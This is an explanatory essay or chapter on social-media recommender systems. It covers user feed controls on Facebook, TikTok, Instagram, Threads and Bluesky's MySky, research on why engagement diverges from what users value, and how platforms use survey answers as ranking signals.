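A feedback button can change a ranking directly and also provide data for the system's predictions. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, pressing "Show more" or "Show less" on a Facebook post temporarily raises or lowers the scores of that post and others like it. The system also predicts how likely each user is to press "Show more", partly from the posts on which they pressed it in the past 180 days.

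Topic sliders have a weaker effect than they appear to. TikTok's cover about a dozen subjects, and its *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) states that they "won't eliminate any topics entirely". Someone who wants no sport at all needs a keyword filter, which TikTok has extended with AI to catch synonyms too. Filters are stricter than sliders but less precise. Meta's *User Control* suggests that a vegetarian could hide suggested posts containing "meat" or "steak", but this would also hide a post about giving up meat.

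Resetting a feed clears what the platform has inferred about the user, and the platform starts again from new behaviour. It still learns in the same way, so a person who goes back to watching the same videos will probably end up with much the same feed.

### Instructions in plain language

On October 13, 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests, or object to recommendations, in their own words. Users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026), and a large language model interprets what they write. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. However, the company combines users' instructions with its existing signals, a point Trattner considers crucial in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026).

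Instagram has a similar tool called Your Algorithm. It began as a test in Reels in October 2025, then reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. It opens with a list of topics that Meta's AI has inferred from the user's recent activity. The user can delete or add topics and, in a separate field, list things they want to see less of.

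Such a list is a simple natural-language profile, a written description of someone's tastes that they can read and correct. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained in June, in an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, that these lists became possible because language models can now name a cluster of items with similar embeddings, for example "men's fashion". As with the labels of autoencoder features, the name may not match what the ranking model was responding to.

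On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can ask for changes to their feed in a public post beginning "Dear Algo". The request lasts three days, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*). This suits someone following a football tournament, but not someone who wants to see less about a miscarriage, because they would have to ask publicly.

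Asking a language model to check every item against every request would be far too slow on a large platform. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a cheaper method, which adds one term to the value formula:

score = Σ weightₖ × signalₖ + w_control × v(u, i, r)

Here v estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i, given the written request r, and w_control sets how much the request counts. The researchers had language models write requests for films and judge how well various films met them, which produced 220,000 examples. They then trained two embedding models to imitate the judgments:

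v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The platform can compute g for every item in advance, so each new request needs only one new embedding. The comparison takes little compute and is the same one X's Phoenix uses to find candidates, so a request can affect retrieval as well as ranking. Someone who asks for long history documentaries but has never watched one may have none among their candidates, in which case reordering wouldn't help.

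When the system had no viewing history and put almost all the weight on the request, it answered "Movies with a green ogre" with two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. Ranking the films by each score and combining the ranks worked better than adding the two scores directly. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the scores were distributed too differently to add sensibly. Facebook's demotions had a related problem when a few posts scored a billion.

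### When people ask for one thing and click on another

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing items about the illness.

Suppose this person asks for no more videos about illness, and the platform treats the request as another term in the sum, adding 0.4 to the score of every other video. A gardening video with an engagement score of 0.2 now scores 0.6 and ranks above a medical video with 0.3. A month later the person watches one medical report to the end, and the model raises the engagement score of such videos to 0.7. The medical video ranks first again, although the person never withdrew the request. An eligibility filter would have excluded it regardless of its score.

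Meta combines instructions with other signals, which leaves this conflict between instructions and behaviour unresolved. One argument for letting behaviour eventually override instructions is that people forget old settings and their interests come back. Trattner accepts this for a mild "show less", but he argues that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated period unless the user changes it. He also wants platforms to distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. Among existing controls, a Threads request lasts three days and Meta's "snooze" on suggested posts lasts 30, while Facebook describes the effect of "Show less" only as temporary.

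A strict exclusion has drawbacks too, since a filter for illness could also hide news of a hospital closing. To address this, Trattner proposes that the platform show how it interpreted a request, let the user correct it, and leave alone any accounts the user deliberately follows.

### MySky

MySky, formerly called GreenEarth, gives users more direct control over ranking than any of these tools. It runs on Bluesky, a social network whose open protocol lets anyone supply a feed. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced it in DiResta and Kramer (2026), *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. Its settings are arranged in the order of the pipeline's stages.

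The first group of sliders controls where posts come from. In the panel shown, 30 per cent come from accounts the user follows, 20 per cent from posts those accounts liked, 25 per cent from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25 per cent from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Another slider sets the maximum age of posts, from a few hours to a week.

The second group of controls sets the value formula. MySky scores each post for predicted engagement and for how constructive it is. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise the constructiveness score, while generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. An angry post can still do well. The score builds on text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.

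Both weights are 0.5 by default. Changing them can put a different post first, as with the reply weight on X, but here each user, rather than the company, sets the weights.

After scoring posts, the system applies penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where a post came from and how much each component contributed to its position. This explains the final arithmetic, but the engagement score still comes from a learned model with the usual unlabelled embeddings. Users can also adjust how much constructiveness counts, but they cannot change how it is defined. Stray plans to add a language model that scores posts against a description in the user's own words, which would give users some control over the definition.

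MySky had over 60,000 daily users on September 24, 2026, according to its developers' count in AT Protocol's *MySky*, though the count does not show how many of them have ever moved a slider. Bluesky's mobile app had about 3 million daily users in July, according to The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026), so roughly one in 50 Bluesky users was using MySky.

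### Tests of existing controls

Early evidence on feedback buttons was discouraging. *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations* (Gahntz, 2023) summarises "Does This Button Work?", a crowdsourced study of YouTube by Gahntz's colleagues at Mozilla, which found that the controls were confusing and that unwanted videos often kept appearing. In the same year, the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon described a Facebook user with health anxiety who kept getting distressing medical posts after asking for "less of this" more than 100 times. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* recounts the case. One person's experience can't show how often this happens, but a plausible explanation is that anxious people may look at alarming posts for longer, and this viewing time can outweigh their requests.

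The most careful recent test is an audit of TikTok. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones and found a way to copy one account's history onto others. They could then make accounts with identical pasts behave differently and compare the feeds. They did this five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

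1. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed.
2. Some copies of the account skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then marked them "Not interested".
3. Half of each group carried on, and the other half went back to watching the topic without objecting.

Both skipping and the button reduced the topic's share of the feed, and the button usually worked better. The accounts watched each video before pressing the button, which sent a mixed signal, so it may work even better for people who press it immediately. The button is hard to find, because users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu.

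In the third phase, many of the accounts that resumed watching had feeds full of the topic again, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. A user who goes back to cooking videos may want this. But Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a leaflet about TikTok's settings, tells people who press "Not interested" that similar videos, topics or trends "won't be recommended to you". Someone trying to give up gambling could reasonably take that to mean that giving in and watching betting videos one evening won't undo the request.

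Trials of plain-language controls have been small. Carroll and colleagues tested theirs with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, who felt more in control and more satisfied than with traditional filters, and engaged just as much. Princeton researchers built Bonsai, which turns a description such as "funny posts about dogs" into suggested accounts, hashtags and feeds for the user to edit. Fifteen Bluesky users tried it for an average of 12 days (Schwarz, *What happens when social media users take back control?*, 2026). Most enjoyed shaping their feeds but found it took considerable effort. According to *Bonsai* (2025), their expectations also rose because they had spelled out what they wanted and could see when the feed failed to deliver it.

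### Defaults and other people

There are serious arguments for letting users choose. People want different things from a feed, and they can ask in writing for things that have never shown up in anyone's clicks. User choice also avoids having the company decide what is good for people. If everyone could set their own objective, the platform might not seem to need to choose one.

Most people probably leave the settings alone. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely touch the traditional controls. The usage figures that platforms publish are hard to interpret. TikTok reported in June 2025 that its filters had been used on over 200 million words. If that counts the words people entered, it could mean anything from two million people with a full list of 100 words to 200 million with one word each, on an app with over a billion users. Tech and Social Cohesion argues that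 people do use controls when these are intuitive, citing the Letterboxd study. But the 19 participants in that study had agreed to try the tool, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how many others would look for it.

If few people change the settings, the default matters more than the options. Suppose a control improves the feed by 10 points on some scale for the 4 per cent of users who adjust it. The average gain across all users is 0.4 points, which is less than the gain from a default that improves everyone's feed by half a point. Companies also decide how easy a choice is to find and whether it lasts. European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* says that most made the option "hardly accessible or non-sticky", where "non-sticky" means that it does not stay on.

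Even if all users carefully adjusted their settings, some problems would remain, because feeds affect people other than the ones reading them. Someone targeted by a false rumour can filter it out of her own feed, but not out of her neighbours' feeds. People who post also respond to their whole audience. If one reader in 50 switches to constructive posts, a politician who gains followers by insulting opponents can still appeal to the other 49. Mosseri expects that software AI might one day generate for each person separately would give people more agency, but he worries that at the extreme they might no longer have any shared experience to talk about.

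## Why engagement differs from what users value

Most people keep the default feed, which is optimised mainly for engagement. This would matter little if people engaged most with what they valued most. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, began early on to study whether people do.

### Recommenders as a case of misalignment

A standard worry in alignment is that a system will pursue something measurable instead of what people care about. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommenders were already doing this. Companies optimised them for clicks and time spent, which Vendrov and Nixon considered only weakly correlated with what users care about. They wanted recommenders to aim for what people would choose with more information and time to think. They also saw recommenders as good practice for aligning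 more capable AI, because billions of people use them and powerful organisations constantly try to manipulate them.

Vendrov and Nixon made a speculative estimate of the harm. People spent at least 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time per year. If aligned recommenders would make that time 1 per cent better, the existing ones deprive people of the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. The 1 per cent was a guess, and Vendrov and Nixon thought the total could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

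The essay also blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, weaker thinking and political radicalisation. A commenter objected that the sources for this were mostly news articles or papers on other topics, and doubted that anyone had shown a major problem. The commenter added that without a clear problem to fix, changing a recommender could as easily do harm as good. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence of harm was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not depend on it.

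The commenter also asked why outsiders should expect to do better than the companies, unless a company's interests conflicted with those of its users. One answer is that a company can misjudge what its users want even if its only interest is pleasing them.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants to make users happy but can observe only what they do. The company is like a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

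In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how visits tend to go. Four quantities determine the result:

- value (v), the average benefit of an item while the user still wants more
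- span (q), the chance after each item that the user still wants more
- moreishness (p), the chance that an item makes the impulsive self carry on
- the outside option (W), what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere

On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and then watches another p/(1 − p) on impulse. The extra items bring no benefit, and each costs W in lost time:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

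net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take a video app with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user wants five videos and gains 2 from each. If the company makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else, this happens:

| Moreishness | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.92 an average visit would leave the user worse off by 1.5, so the reflective self stops opening the app. The company sees viewing almost triple and then disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues compare quitting like this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

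The company could not have detected the problem from viewing time alone. If moreishness stays at zero and the span rises to 8/9, the user also watches nine videos, but the net benefit is 18 instead of 6. An A/B test that measures session length would give the same result in both cases. The late-night viewing that followed the Chinese bedtime campaign is similarly ambiguous.

Some moreishness can help users, since gripping videos may also be better ones. Suppose a video's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. The user's net benefit then peaks at 11 when p is 0.5. But viewing keeps rising until p is about 0.93, when the user watches around 19 videos for no net benefit.

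People can also watch more and benefit less without being impulsive. If a company replaces short tutorials with a padded series, the span might rise to 0.9 while the value falls to 1.5. The user would then watch ten videos instead of five and get half the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial only if it is more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value.

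A company can look for signs of moreishness in other behaviour. It is a bad sign if sessions get longer while fewer people open the app. It is also a bad sign if many people leave when reminded to take a break, because they probably had no considered reason to be there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

The model leaves out habit and assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit. It also treats the preferences people have on reflection as their real ones. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regret, instead describes self-control as a single calculation that weighs reward, effort and missed alternatives at each moment. The model's equations would still work under that description, because they need only some chance that people continue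 past the point of benefit. But it would be harder to explain why a person's calm judgment at one time should overrule a different judgment they make at another.

### Temptation and the alternatives

People fail to resist the temptation to use media 76 per cent of the time, a higher rate than for any other temptation, according to research cited in *SwitchTube* (2026). Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item a tempted person picks, rather than how long they stay. Each item has some enrichment (u), which is what the person would really get from it, and some temptation (t), which is its pull at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest

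choice score = λu + (1 − λ)t

where λ is the weight they give to enrichment when choosing. The options always include something outside the platform. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

Here are some invented options for a person with λ = 0.25:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
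|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Scrolling through another app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Studying for an exam | 12 | 0 | 3 |

If the person can switch to another app, recommending only the documentary fails, because they leave to scroll there and gain nothing. They would choose the science show over the other app and get a value of 6 from it. Adding the cat video reduces that to 1, even though the science show is still available. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar danger in long menus. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of triggering an impulse, a page of ten has a 65 per cent chance of triggering at least one.

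The science show is a bad recommendation for a student who would otherwise study, because it replaces something worth 12 with something worth 6. The documentary is better because the student will ignore it and go back to work. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full knowledge of its users should at each step recommend the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, allowing for what the person might do instead.

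Real platforms have to infer these quantities. Choices reveal only the choice score, which mixes enrichment with temptation. Ratings also mix the two, but Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating something than when choosing it. If that weight is 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, the cat video scores 7.75 in choices and 3.25 in ratings, and only an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 10 fit both scores. A platform would also have to estimate the weights, which requires data from many users and further assumptions. Nor can it tell from its own data whether someone who left went to study or to gamble, so Anwar and colleagues suggest asking people how worthwhile their time off the platform is.

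The researchers have tested the method only in simulations, where it did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings. When the alternatives outside the platform were worse than what it offered, ranking by clicks beat recommending only the most enriching items, because it kept people away from those alternatives. A further test used real film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, so the test shows only that the method works if the model is right. The model also suits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where someone who sees a post has usually already read it.

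### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on Twitter by asking 806 American users about posts from their own feeds. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, with the two feeds mixed in random order. Some took part more than once, so there were 1,730 pairs of feeds.

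Because both feeds belonged to the same person at the same moment, the comparison allows for whom people choose to follow. The preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants varied in the chronological feed:

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
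| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In the audit, users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, so it does not support the claim that people dislike what ranking gives them. For political posts, they modestly preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so their behaviour favoured ranking more clearly than their answers did.

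Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether rankings bring users back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Part of the measured increase in hostility could come from a larger number of political posts, because the study counted posts that the reader did not consider political as containing no hostility.

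The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty posts in a row is unlike scrolling. The effect on feelings about the other side is a reaction to single posts and may not last. The data are good evidence that engagement and stated wishes can diverge, but they predate X's current ranker and don't show how far the two diverge on X today.

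February 2023 was also an unusual month on Twitter. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data for 376 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Elon Musk's posts appeared in 94 of their chronological feeds and 179 of their ranked ones. Ranking made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared them, and a few other traits. The result is correlational, but it fits Wiedemann's suggestion that a ranker trained on reactions can favour one political side without anyone intending it.

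Divisive and unreliable posts attract engagement on other platforms too. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) studied more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that a user's links to lower-quality news drew more engagement than the same user's links to better news. The difference therefore can't be explained by people who share poor sources having more engaged followers.

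### Likes, reposts and replies

More recent data from X suggest that some kinds of engagement reflect what users value much better than others do. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers compared the participants' ordering of the values with the ordering in the posts, on a scale from −1 (a complete reversal) to 1 (a perfect match).

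Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but ranking pulled feeds away from those values. Among these posts, it promoted values slightly opposed to users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely did, at 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that the system responds by showing them more to argue with. Twitter's 2023 value formula weighted replies far above likes, so it may have favoured the action that reveals least about what people value. The evidence is thin, because replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement and the researchers had 961 labelled actions from 149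 people, which implies only about 65 replies. The data also predate the January 2026 rebuild.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by stated preference, or what people say they want when asked. They took the twenty or so posts each person had answered questions about, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, and they made readers happier.

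The improvement was partly one-sided. The new feeds were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer posts from the other side. They were less hostile because they contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who could choose each post they see might therefore see less abuse of their own side and fewer views they disagree with. The two rankings did not differ significantly in how posts made readers feel about either side.

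This result may partly reflect how the study was set up. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the posts, so there may have been few civil ones from the other side to choose. Many posts also tied, because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility instead of at random, hostile posts became much rarer and readers did not see more from their own side. An earlier Facebook study that Milli and colleagues discuss found that ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism by race and religion. Political favouritism may be different because people endorse it on reflection, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove it.

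Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences, the ones people show by their choices, over stated ones. People may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, or describe the person they would like to be. Someone who rents *Lawrence of Arabia* and never watches it has misjudged what they would want to watch, and a service that relied on their rental list would keep sending them long epics. The commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay raised a similar problem. If people gave low ratings to all their "unvirtuous fun", a recommender that followed those ratings could become so dull that they stopped using it.

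Users' answers about their feelings can also mislead. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a system trained to avoid anger might hide posts that people are right to be angry about, such as reports of the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question whether satisfying preferences can justify recommender systems at all.

### When to trust actions and when to trust answers

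Behaviour is most reliable as a guide to what users value when the options are similar. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Two gardening videos of similar length and style may come close to meeting these conditions, so watch time is a reasonable guide to which one a person would rather see. It is a poor guide to how much of a feed should be gardening videos and how much should be celebrity fights, because the two are too different to meet the conditions. A platform could therefore use people's survey answers to set the mix of content types, and their behaviour to choose items within each type.

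Some actions also involve more thought than others. Opening the app is a better sign of benefit than staying on it, because in the two-selves model only the reflective self decides whether to open it. Reposting shares a post under the user's own name, and in Epstein and colleagues' data it matched stated values better than liking or replying did. Lingering on a post is probably the weakest sign of what users value, since disturbing content also holds people's attention.

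Survey answers are most useful when people are responding to something they have just seen and have no reason to flatter themselves. "Are you glad you watched this?" is a better question than "Would you like to watch more documentaries?", because people are bad at predicting what they will want to watch. Platforms already use survey answers about single items as ranking signals, though they have far fewer answers than clicks.

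When what a user asks for conflicts with what they click on, a platform can learn more by acting on the request for a while. Suppose someone asks for documentaries but has always skipped them. The platform could show them more documentaries for a month, at times when they are not too tired to choose one, then check again what they watch and what they say they want. If they watch some and are glad they did, the old clicks were misleading. If they still skip every one, the request was probably an aspiration, and the platform should go back to showing videos they will watch and not regret.

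## Signals of value other than engagement

Platforms can ask users about only a tiny share of the items they show, so a feed that ranks by survey answers has to predict nearly all of those answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that about one in 200 video views on their platform comes with a questionnaire and that users click on fewer than 2 per cent of them, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

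### From an answer to a ranking score

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook turns survey answers into a ranking signal for its short videos:

1. Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. It weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, and reduces each one to a yes or a no.
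3. It trains a small model to predict the answer. The inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, and features of the user and the video.
4. It runs the small model on candidate videos and feeds the result into the value formula.

Before this, Meta identified people's interests with a rule of thumb. Only 48 per cent of the videos it picked matched users' interests, according to their own answers. The model raised this to 63 per cent, so more than a third of its picks were still wrong.

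TikTok adds its survey predictions to the score in the same way. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula:

final score = Σ wᵢ × P(answerᵢ) + other scores

Suppose a video of two celebrities quarrelling has an engagement score of 0.60 and a 0.30 chance that the viewer would call it satisfying. A gardening video has an engagement score of 0.50 and a 0.60 chance. With a survey weight of 0.5, the totals are:

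- Quarrel: 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.75
- Gardening: 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80

The quarrel video ranks first on engagement alone, but the gardening video ranks first if the survey gets a weight above one-third. The company still has to choose that weight, and the survey doesn't measure how much watch time a satisfied viewer is worth.

Li and colleagues, who work at Kuaishou, use a different route, in which the answers change the main model's predictions. If one set of parameters learned from clicks and answers together, the clicks would drown out the answers. They therefore give the answers a small set of parameters of their own, which the click data cannot alter. Training then takes pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other, and reduces

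−log σ(β[log(y⁺/s⁺) − log(y⁻/s⁻)])

Here y is the main model's score, s is the survey model's score, and the plus and minus signs mark the better and worse video. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss shrinks as the main model's preference for the better video grows relative to the survey model's. Only the main model ranks the live feed.

### Who answers

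People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. Suppose TikTok shows a survey about a video to 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional users. 4 per cent of the frequent users answer, but only 1 per cent of the occasional users do. Of the 40 frequent users who answer, 30 like the video, and so do 5 of the 10 occasional users. In the raw result, 35 of the 50 respondents, or 70 per cent, like the video.

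Yu and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the chance that the person would give one. Each frequent user's answer counts 25 times and each occasional user's counts 100 times:

(30 × 25 + 5 × 100) ÷ (40 × 25 + 10 × 100) = 62.5 per cent

This is the average of the two groups' rates, 75 and 50 per cent. In practice, TikTok trains a second model to predict who will answer. The correction made the survey model better at telling liked videos from disliked ones, especially for people who seldom answer. Its overall score rose from 0.74 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

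The correction works only if people who answer the survey resemble those who don't but have the same recorded traits. If unhappy occasional users are the least likely to reply, the weighted result will still be too high. The correction also can't fix answers from people who tap any button to dismiss the survey, a problem Yu and colleagues leave for later work.

The timing of a survey can also exclude people. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so a viewer who dislikes a video and leaves after two seconds is never asked about it.

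### What practitioners agreed on

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people, including staff of seven large platforms. The participants discussed 20 propositions drawn from public information and their own experience. The paper lists the public evidence for each proposition separately, so readers can tell documented results from what participants said.

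| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform better than a chronological feed does | Yes. In 2020 tests of nearly chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram |
| Giving weight to quality scores often raises retention in the long run | Yes, from Facebook and YouTube |
| Posts with high predicted engagement are often of lower quality | Yes, from many studies, though two found more poor content in chronological feeds |
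| Posts that engage a varied audience tend to be of higher quality | Yes, from Facebook and Twitter |
| Survey answers about single items tend to agree with quality scores | Yes. Ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation on Facebook by 12 per cent in 15 days |
| Effortful actions, such as long comments, matter more for retention than quick ones | Little. YouTube's 2012 move from clicks towards watch time is the only case cited |
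| Ranking by predicted survey answers helps retention | None that the participants knew of |

The paper's abstract presents the last claim as a finding, but it is based on what several platforms reported about their own unpublished models. The platforms also said that some surveys had not helped, and that this depended on the wording and on how the company defined retention.

Five of the seven platforms already used predicted survey answers in ranking. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that Pinterest uses in-app surveys and manual quality labels, and has published a guide to encourage other companies to do the same.

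One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers at around 0.2, which limits the effect of a survey term on the ranking. If half of all answers are positive, a well-calibrated model with that correlation predicts a chance of a positive answer between 0.4 and 0.6 for about two-thirds of videos. The predictions for the quarrel and the gardening video might then differ by 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the survey term would need a weight above 1 to reverse their order.

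The wording of survey questions matters a great deal. Participants had often got different results when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

A company can also word its survey questions to get a result it already wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to find misinformation, but it weakens the survey as independent evidence of what users want.

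### Newer tests

Companies have since published some of the missing evidence on retention. All four tests below compared random groups of users on live feeds.

| Test | Survey question | Complaints and answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook Reels | Does this match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Are you satisfied with this video? | "Dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% in two parts of the app | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5%, seven-day retention +0.04% in both |
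| Yu and colleagues | Did you like it? Is it suitable for TikTok? | Reports −1.8%, dislikes −2.6% | Long-term retention +0.01%, from one refinement of the model |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Would you return for more like this? | Reports −1.4%, "not interested" −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.03% |

The question in the last row comes from *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta staff. They asked people how likely they were to return to the app for more posts like the one they had just been shown, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped. For comparison, they asked other users whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

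They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model using people's past behaviour was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 per cent, while the other two answers added almost nothing. This is compatible with Meta's report that the interest survey improved retention on Reels. An answer may do little to predict whether one person opens the app tomorrow and still help the company choose videos that bring slightly more people back.

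To use the signal, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict a positive answer, with probability p, and adjusted the score only when the prediction was fairly clear:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

The thresholds were set so that about 80 per cent of the boosts and 60 per cent of the demotions would be correct. This means that about 40 per cent of the demotions apply to videos the viewer would have welcomed.

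Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the true gain could be close to zero. Complaints fell by much more, and that result was clearer. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value.

I have a more basic doubt about the question, which asks whether people expect to do what the platform wants. Someone trying to give up betting could truthfully answer "very likely" after a betting video. That answer would predict their return very well, but it wouldn't show whether they were glad they came back.

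In all four tests, engagement or retention rose along with satisfaction, which is encouraging for companies considering surveys. But companies mostly publish changes they have launched, and they seldom launch changes that lose users. The tests don't show what happens to a survey term that makes people happier but reduces watch time.

### Rewards for later behaviour

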